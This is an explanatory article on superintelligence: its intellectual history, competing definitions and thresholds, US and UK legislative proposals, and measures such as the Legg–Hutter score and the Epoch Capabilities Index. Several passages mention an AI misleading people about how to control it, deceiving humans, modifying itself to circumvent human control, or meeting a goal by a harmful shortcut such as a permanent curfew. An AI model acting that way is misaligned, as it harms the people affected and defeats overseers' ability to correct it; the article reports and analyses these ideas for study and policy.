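# Superintelligence: what it means, the human and artificial routes to it, and why it could be hard to control

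## Where the idea of superintelligence came from

Superintelligence is an intellect, of any origin, that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Writers differ on which humans it would have to exceed, and by how much. It might be a machine, a biologically enhanced person, or people and machines working as one system. The machine form is called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less capable AI system, about as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. The alternative to building a machine is intelligence amplification, which means improving people's mental abilities through biology, tools, implants or organisation, with the person remaining part of the thinking system.

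Three texts on amplification, dating from 1956 to 1962, came before the best-known definition of a superintelligent machine. They explain how a person of ordinary ability could make something cleverer than themselves.

### Amplifying the mind

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, began with a shortage. Society had problems beyond anyone's understanding, and the usual response, to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes, could not help much: intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. Ashby thought that breeding cleverer people would be as misdirected as a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. Physical strength had come from the steam engine. A modern workman had a thousand horsepower at his disposal and supplied about a tenth of one himself, a ratio of ten thousand, and the same ratio applied to an average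 mind would give an IQ of a million. (The figure is a flourish. An IQ ranks a person within a population, so multiplying it has no clear meaning.)

To explain how such an amplifier could work, Ashby described problem solving as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing candidates is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, there are 50¹³, or roughly 2⁷³, strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, spell out that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out every false variant, so a mathematician's skill lies in rejecting the false ones.

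Ashby measured selection in this sense in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of alternatives. If a man knows two plumbers and decides to telephone one of them, he makes a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds the number in a directory of 50,000 entries, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man's small selection has led to a larger one, much as a stoker's shovelling leads to a larger release of energy from the burning coal.

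Ashby's design applies this to machines. The engineer couples a solver to whatever needs changing, and builds the solver to keep disturbing that system with random changes until a chosen condition holds. Ashby had built a small example, the Homeostat, whose four interacting boxes each moved a needle. When a bystander upset the settings, the device worked through a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until all four needles were steady at the centre again. Ashby had not foreseen which combination would work. That was his reply to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select: the designer chooses the condition, and the machine finds a combination that meets it. The demonstration is sound but tiny. An economy can be arranged in so many ways that a solver would have to rely mainly on some method of narrowing the search.

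In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a very close coupling between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for decisions. Computers of the time could handle a problem once somebody had formulated it, but Licklider wanted them to help with the formulating too. He seems not to have expected the partnership to last. WordDisk's encyclopaedia article *Man Computer Symbiosis* reports Bardini's reading of him, that machine thinking would eventually surpass human direction and become independent of it.

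Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the broadest account in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as one system, and argued that improving any part changes what the whole can do. To show the effect of a worse tool, he tied a brick to a pencil, which made writing slow and clumsy. He argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have recorded different things, and so thought different things. He also recommended that augmentation researchers be the first to use their own results, so that each gain would speed up the search for the next.

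### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed that a machine could carry out that loop of improvement itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition best known through later writers who quote it, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

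Good's condition was that the machine be willing to explain how to control it, not that people know how before they switch it on. People would therefore have to trust its advice on the subject where a hostile machine would have the most reason to mislead them. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

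Vinge gave his essay as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- interfaces between computers and people so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
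- biological improvement of the human intellect.

He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of human affairs would fail after it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away.

Vinge noticed that people who talk about superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, or IA, to contrast them with AI. Later writers commonly include biological enhancement in IA as well. Vinge thought every improvement in access to information was already a small step towards IA, though the developers often did not recognise it. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. He also believed IA was very likely easier to achieve than AI, because evolution has already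 solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on ourselves should be easier than finding out what we are and then constructing it.

The second half of Vinge's argument assumed that developers would find out what people are before building AI. Instead, they trained large networks on what people had written, and got a wide range of abilities without a theory of any of them. His comparison may still hold for some tasks, but this part of his reasoning does not.

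Vinge had used the word "superintelligence" in passing, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a settled meaning. His 1998 article *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do a great deal that no individual can, they are worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the definition broad, compared the artificial and biological routes, and brought the term into general use.

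### Capability, goals, power and consciousness

All of these definitions concern capability, meaning how well a system performs when it works at a task. Arguments about superintelligence often go wrong because they shift from a claim about capability to a claim about something else.

Ashby imagined a machine that would solve social problems by meeting targets he chose: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a minimum family income of £500 a year. It would stop at the first arrangement of society that met all three conditions, and it might meet the crime target through a permanent curfew. A more capable machine would find an acceptable arrangement sooner, but its extra capability would not make it account for a fourth condition that the designer had forgotten to specify. Bostrom later defended a general version of this point, the orthogonality thesis, which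 holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is debatable, but considering it at all requires distinguishing goals from capability.

Power is what a system is in a position to bring about, given its access, money, allies and legal authority. A brilliant prisoner may have far less of it than a dull monarch. Capability can help a system gain power, and much of the worry about control depends on that happening, so a definition of superintelligence should not assume it.

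Vinge's description of computers as "awake" introduces the idea of consciousness, or having experiences. Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires consciousness, and Bostrom's 1998 article explicitly left the question open. Whether a system is conscious may be the most important fact for its welfare, but a machine that plans better than people do would be just as hard for them to stop if it weren't conscious.

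Capability must be further divided into how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A chess engine such as Stockfish beats every human player by a wide margin but can do nothing else, because it only takes in chess positions and outputs moves. An average adult is worse than some specialist or program at nearly everything, but can cook, argue, read a map and learn a new job. Superintelligence requires superhuman ability across a range of tasks about as broad as an average adult's, so a record in one domain does not establish it.

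### Where amplification ends and AI begins

One way to tell the human routes from the artificial ones is to ask whether the system would still work without the person. Licklider's partnership would stop because nobody would set goals or judge results, while the Homeostat would keep running. Ashby's "intelligence amplifier" therefore belongs with AI despite its name, since the designer's part ends when the machine starts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* follows Ashby's usage. Its example, which most people today would call AI, is a chess program that learns from its successes and failures until it makes better decisions than its programmer.

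The test does not always give a clear yes or no. In 1993 Vinge recommended, among other projects, letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a program during play. If the grandmaster left such a team, the program would still produce legal and rather good moves, but the team would lose the strength he added. In 1998 that added strength was worth having. Engines have since become so much stronger than any person that a human partner adds little, and one who often overrules the engine will mostly do damage. The same arrangement of human and program has moved most of the way from amplification to AI. It is therefore better to ask how much performance falls when the person leaves than whether the system still works, and the answer can change from year to year without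 anyone deciding that it should.

### "Super Intelligence" in US federal usage

In September 2026 President Trump complicated the vocabulary further when he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake and proposed "super intelligence" instead. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, immediately pointed out that the term already had a technical meaning. Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between that name and "superior intelligence", and the winner took 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

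The order directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), this covers correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order takes its definition from an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. This definition sets no threshold of ability, so a program that recommends films can count as Super Intelligence in a federal report while being nowhere near superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The summary at the top of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*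 (2026), an analysis for privacy professionals, already blurs the two terms by spelling the federal one as a single word.

The new term may also get its own definition. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November 2026, 60 days, to submit proposed legislative language, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposed text was publicly known by early December, though a draft could have been submitted without being made public. On the day of the deadline, Trump criticised a Fox News journalist for saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported the next morning that he intended to make the new term compulsory in the country. The September order applies only to the executive branch, and federal statutes will still say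 "artificial intelligence" until Congress amends them.

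## What a system must surpass to count as superintelligent

Bostrom's 2014 book tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes that wording in a sample of competing definitions, some based on paid work or profit. Bostrom's definition leaves five choices open: which tasks count, which humans set the standard, how large the lead must be, what tools and time those humans get, and whether they are compared with one system or with every copy its owner can run. Two people who accept the definition but make these choices differently can disagree about whether a given machine qualifies.

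### The five choices

Most definitions cover only cognitive tasks, so a machine does not have to be good at physical work such as bricklaying. They differ over whether it must outperform humans at most of these tasks, nearly all or all. Such proportions depend on how the tasks are listed. If a list counts mathematics as 500 tasks and nursing as one, machines will surpass humans at "most tasks" sooner than if it does the reverse. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes one way to avoid this problem, the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI" is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This rule is clear but leaves out unpaid work.

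Fletcher and Khan also complain that AI companies compare their systems with "humans" without saying which ones. The word could mean the best person at each task, someone picked at random, an average, or all of humanity working together. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, is more exact. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system in this framework performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

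Outperforming everybody can mean having a better average across all tasks than any living person, or beating the best person at each task. Nobody is at once the world's best chess player, tax lawyer and translator of Korean, so a system could meet the first standard and still lose to some specialist at every task. Superhuman performance in the Levels framework means the second, stricter standard, applied to every task it covers.

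The size of the lead is hard to specify because intelligence has no agreed unit. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a statistical rule. For each family of tasks, the system's average lead over a group of experts is divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences in score divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A result of 2 or more counts as superhuman, though the full definition adds other conditions, including continuing self-improvement. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the system needs a lead of 0.04 on a test of 25 tasks but only 0.002 on a test of 10,000. The rule can therefore show that a lead is real without showing that it is large, as "greatly exceeds" requires.

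The same proposal gives the experts and the system identical constraints, including a cap on cost. Few other definitions mention tools or time.

The choice between one system and many matters because software is easy to copy. Ten thousand copies of a program with average ability will do more work than any one person, though no copy is cleverer than average. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids comparing many AIs with one person by comparing groups of AIs with groups of people. It describes superintelligence as capable of feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans", and suggests that the bare minimum is a large number of well-coordinated AGIs, each better than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed.

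### Five definitions compared

The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a ban on superintelligence, describes systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's report on the statement, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025), shortened this to AI "vastly more capable than humans". That wording changes "significantly" to "vastly" and leaves out both the word "all" and the cognitive tasks.

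Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They reserve the term ASI for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They chose a standard this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances.

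The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, sets a much lower threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

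| Definition | Tasks | Humans to beat | Margin | Humans' tools and time | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Nearly every domain of interest | Unspecified | "Greatly exceeds" | Unspecified | Either |
| Levels of AGI, top level | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Every individual | Any lead | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Every individual | "Significantly" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
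| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all human activities | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | A reliable win, perhaps ten times faster | 2010 technology, ten years | Many instances can count as one |
| Sanders–Casar bill, performance test | Most domains or tasks | Unspecified | Any lead | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Two technology companies, including Meta, put an adjective before "superintelligence". In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know each user well and help them pursue their own aims. He contrasted it with a centrally directed system that would automate all valuable work. "Personal" describes who directs the system and whom it serves, but it doesn't specify a level of performance, so a very good assistant could be called a personal superintelligence without outperforming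 anyone.

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that stays within limits and works in the service of people, and he expected it to tend to specialize in particular domains, with medicine as a leading example. His definition doesn't require the breadth that every definition in the table does, and the Levels framework would class a superb diagnostic system as narrow AI. Suleyman also made obedience part of the meaning. A broadly superhuman system that stopped serving people would no longer fit his term, but it would still be superintelligent.

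### A chess engine, AlphaFold and a large company

Under the Levels of AGI framework, a system must be both superhuman and general to count as "Artificial Superintelligence". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the framework's table, which lists the chess engine Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI". The original framework had only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Stockfish ranks lowest for breadth on both scales. The extra levels matter for a system that is superhuman at half of all cognitive work, because under the original framework it must be classed as either narrow or general.

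AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, appears in the same "Superhuman Narrow" cell. Whether it belongs there depends on the tools the humans may use. AlphaFold easily beats unaided biochemists, who can hardly begin the task. With a laboratory, however, they can crystallise the protein, scatter X-rays off it and work out the structure. Prediction contests score entries against structures measured in this way, so by that standard AlphaFold cannot beat people who have the equipment and enough time to use it. But it can cover far more proteins. Structural biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 structures in about half a century when AlphaFold 2 appeared, and the program's public database passed 200 million in 2022. On the Genewein team's terms, AlphaFold outdoes 2010's experts at covering the world's proteins, but not necessarily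 at getting one protein right. The team still rules it out as an ASI because it works in a single domain.

A large company is harder to classify. It can assign each task to whichever employee does it best, and so outperform any one person across a wide range of work, but Bostrom's 1998 article excluded companies. A company might also miss the Levels framework's top grade, since it would have to employ the world's best person at every task. It does not qualify under *From AGI to ASI*, which requires an ASI to outperform an organisation of that size. The question does not arise under the Sanders–Casar bill, which covers only artificial systems.

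A company that uses AI throughout is a mixture of people and AI, so the answer depends on whether the AI counts as part of the company or as one of its tools.

### Why the human baseline moves

If people may use any tool, no chess engine can be superhuman at chess, because a person can run the same engine and copy its moves. The same reasoning applies to any task. Genewein and colleagues argue that humans could always match an ASI by first building one and then giving it the problem. A definition that compares machines with people who have the latest technology therefore sets a standard that rises whenever the machines improve.

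Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology to stop that rise. These experts have search engines, laboratories and good software, but the paper assumes that they could not build an ASI within ten years and let it do the work. A fixed date also makes statements from different years comparable. However, nobody can run the test. It would take twenty thousand experts ten years, or 200,000 person-years, on one problem, and it becomes harder every year to find people who can work as if it were 2010. The nearest substitute is a problem on which a research field has already spent decades without success, but such problems are a small and atypical sample of human activity.

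Genewein and colleagues also consider a test with a moving baseline, under which a system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. Chess engines are already close to this point at chess. Across all domains, the bar could be considerably higher than the 2010 one, since people with good AI tools might go on contributing for a long time. Genewein and colleagues prefer the fixed 2010 baseline. They worry that readers would take "human obsolescence" to mean that people no longer matter, when people would still have to use the system to produce things they find worthwhile.

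Biological enhancement also moves the baseline. If a definition requires an intellect to outperform all humans, an enhanced person can never meet it, because they are human. Each success would only raise the standard for "best human". A definition that covers intellects of any origin has to specify the people in the baseline as well as their tools, for instance by limiting it to unenhanced humans alive in a stated year.

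### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove humans from the definition altogether. In 2007 they proposed a score for any agent, whether person, animal or program, according to how well it achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate. (Both are among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the score as its theoretical background.) The formula is

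Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, a process that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The task is part of it, because the rewards fix what counts as success.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, a limit that stops one environment from dominating by offering larger prizes.
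- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights are necessary because E is infinite, and the unweighted sum could grow without limit. They also build in a preference for simple explanations, since a simple environment counts for more than a complicated one.

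Suppose there are only three environments, with invented program lengths far shorter than real ones. In the first, the agent earns reward by always pressing the same button, in the second by alternating two buttons, and in the third by winning at chess. A generalist learns the button games well but plays chess badly, while a specialist plays perfect chess but earns no reward in the button games.

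| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0.2 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.328. The specialist scores 1/64, or about 0.016. Perfection at one complicated game scores about a twentieth as much as fair competence at two simple ones, so chess engines do not count as highly intelligent under this measure.

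AIXI, an agent Hutter devised before the measure existed, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the hypotheses, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it experiments whenever it expects the information to increase later rewards. It is optimal only on average, so another agent may do better in a particular environment. In the toy case, an agent that knew from the start which environment it faced could score 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.391. AIXI would have to find out by acting, so it might score a little less.

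Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. That would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They compare the theory with thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build an engine. AIXI is therefore an upper limit on the scale, and any superintelligence people build would fall below it.

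One objection is that K depends on the reference machine. If the machine has the rules of chess built in, the chess environment might need only 1 bit while the button games need 3 and 4, so the weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.263, which reverses the ranking although neither agent has changed. The standard reply is that any universal computer can imitate any other with an interpreter program of fixed length. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to any program. But the change can still be large, because c bits can alter a weight by a factor of 2^c. Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in 2015 that for any computable agent there is some reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate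 predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would probably give sensible weights, but they would depend on which data people chose.

Another objection is that the tasks are remote from anything people care about, since almost all computable environments resemble nothing on Earth. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences in this sense. It cites a distinction between "generality", which covers the tasks relevant to humans, and "universality", which covers any task that could practically arise in our universe. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they also offer a softer version that gives such tasks more weight. Either change requires someone to decide what interests humans, so the definition loses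 much of the independence from people that made it attractive.

The measure supports only the claim that intelligence can form a continuous scale with no special point at the human level. It doesn't set a point on the scale where superintelligence begins. Nobody can calculate a person's score, let alone that of ten thousand experts, so Genewein and colleagues still define ASI by comparison with people.

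### What the bar does to a ban

A vague threshold does more harm in a law than in an essay, because under the Sanders–Casar bill it could decide whether somebody goes to prison. Violations could bring sentences of up to 20 years, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report that considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow development once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes that condition.

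The performance threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* appears to have changed before the bill was introduced. In an early summary, Sanders and Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That wording would outlaw a machine that only equalled people, which most researchers would call AGI rather than superintelligence. Reports of the version they introduced on 23 September use only "exceeds" or "beats".

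Including the word "match" in the definition would have made the bar very low. Fletcher and Khan mention a suggestion by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, and a claim in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, released in 2023, had done so. Anyone who accepted those statements could argue that the ban covered products already on sale. Dropping "match" only partly fixes the problem, because the reported definition still doesn't specify which humans a system must exceed. Exceeding an average adult in most domains is far easier than exceeding the best specialist in each, and a court would have to choose between these standards.

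Two other senators had used "match or exceed" a year earlier, but with further conditions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics together. It must work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A system that equals people but cannot modify itself falls outside the definition. The wording also matters less in this bill, because the bill would set up a testing programme and would not ban superintelligence.

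A high bar has the opposite fault. If a law adopted the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, companies could lawfully build anything up to a system that rivals a whole research field, and the ban would apply only once there was a machine that might be able to resist it. Prosecutors would also have to prove a comparison that nobody can carry out, and companies would gain from keeping the matter unclear. Fletcher and Khan make a similar point about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a declaration of AGI has contractual consequences. They argue that such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity about what a system can do.

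Besides systems that meet the performance test, Sanders and Casar would ban those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This would let regulators act before a superintelligence exists. Depending on how the new Department of Artificial Intelligence interpreted "deceive", it could also cover much weaker systems, such as poker programs, which have successfully bluffed people for years.

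British campaigners have defined superintelligence by the danger it poses, without comparing it to human performance. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in 2026, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. The bill covers AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capability to neutralise or circumvent the authorities. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal with a similar definition, based on threats to national security and escape from human oversight. These definitions need no list of tasks, but they measure power rather than intelligence. A narrow hacking program might meet them, while a machine that outthought every scientist alive might not if it had no means of acting against the state.

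The blogger stresstestingreality, in *the problem with defining an agi*, argues that a ban on AGI will work only with a precise threshold. The essay compares this with tax law, where companies restructure themselves to avoid perhaps 80% of what a rule was meant to achieve, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a ban on AGI. The most precise number in the Sanders–Casar bill is 10²⁵, the number of training operations at which a system becomes "advanced AI". Work on such systems would stop until the new department had its staff and clear rules in place. Inspectors can check a count of operations more easily than intelligence, but the same count allows a more capable system as training algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these algorithms improve about threefold a year, meaning that the same performance takes a third as much computation. At that rate, a system that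 needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, and its developer could train it well below the limit.

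## Measuring how far a system stands above human level

A count of training operations measures how much computation a developer used to train a system, not how capable the system is. Tests of ability work well enough while a system is weaker than the people who write them, but they stop working above that level. Researchers have turned to two substitutes, a statistical index that combines many tests and a measure of how well a model predicts text. Both can rank AI models, but neither scale has a point that marks human ability.

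### Why ordinary tests fail above the human range

A test score cannot go above 100%. When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable scored 74.2% with tools. A far better model could score at most 26 points higher, and less if the answer key contains mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years in *Interpreting ECI*. The evaluation group METR tests how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, the older version of this test has mostly reached its ceiling too.

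Harder questions would raise the ceiling, but somebody has to write them and know the answers. One way around this is to set problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematics has many such problems, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, even one that no person could have found. People then only have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant. Most work has no such checker, so if a model proposed a pension reform better than any economist could devise, the economists marking it might mistake its best features for errors.

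IQ cannot measure ability beyond the range of the tests, because it describes how rare a performance is among people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or more. Only one in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or more. That is about nine times the number of people alive, so no sample of people could establish what a performance at that level looks like. The scale also has no true zero, so an "AI with an IQ of 1,000" means no more than Ashby's IQ of a million.

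### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets past the ceilings by linking tests of different difficulty. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, and many models have been tested on several of them. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Each rating depends on the other, but a computer can estimate both together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Psychologists use similar methods, known as item response theory, to compare people who sat different exams.

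The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with C = 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. The gains keep shrinking after that, with scores of 95% at 180 and 98% at 190.

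The same curve shows that estimates become less precise as scores approach the ceiling. If luck can move a score by 2 percentage points, it can shift the estimate of C by 0.8 points for a model scoring around 50%, but by about 4 for one scoring around 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* gets a similar result from a simple model of the real index. One benchmark result there gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The index can therefore measure strong models only while some of its benchmarks remain hard for them.

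Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Like the Celsius scale, which was fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water, it has an arbitrary zero. Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174, set in November 2026, therefore does not mean that it is 16% more capable than GPT-5. The 24-point gap corresponds to a difference in expected benchmark scores. On the invented benchmark, GPT-5 would be expected to score 50% and Claude Fable 5.2 92%. On a much harder one, with D = 200, the expected scores would be 0.7% and 7%. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and publishes the curves that convert it into expected scores.

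Unlike degrees Celsius, the points may not be equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. If he is right, claims about the pace of progress are less certain than they look. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The faster rise in scores shows a faster rise in ability only if a ten-point gain at 150 represents the same improvement as one at 130.

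The larger limitation for measuring superintelligence is that both of the scale's fixed points are AI models. Adding people to the scale is awkward because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse, so a person's position would depend on the mix of benchmarks.

### Log-perplexity

The other substitute needs no questions at all. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

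L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | all tokens before tᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the token that actually comes at position i. L is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Here it is for two imaginary models, counting the three tokens after "I":

| Token | Weaker model's probability | −ln p | Stronger model's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
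| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| **Average (L)** | | **1.54** | | **0.84** |

Perplexity is e^L, which is 4.6 for the weaker model and 2.3 for the stronger. On average, the weaker model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Neither model could reach an L of zero on real text, because writers make choices that nobody could predict, and no one knows exactly how low L can go.

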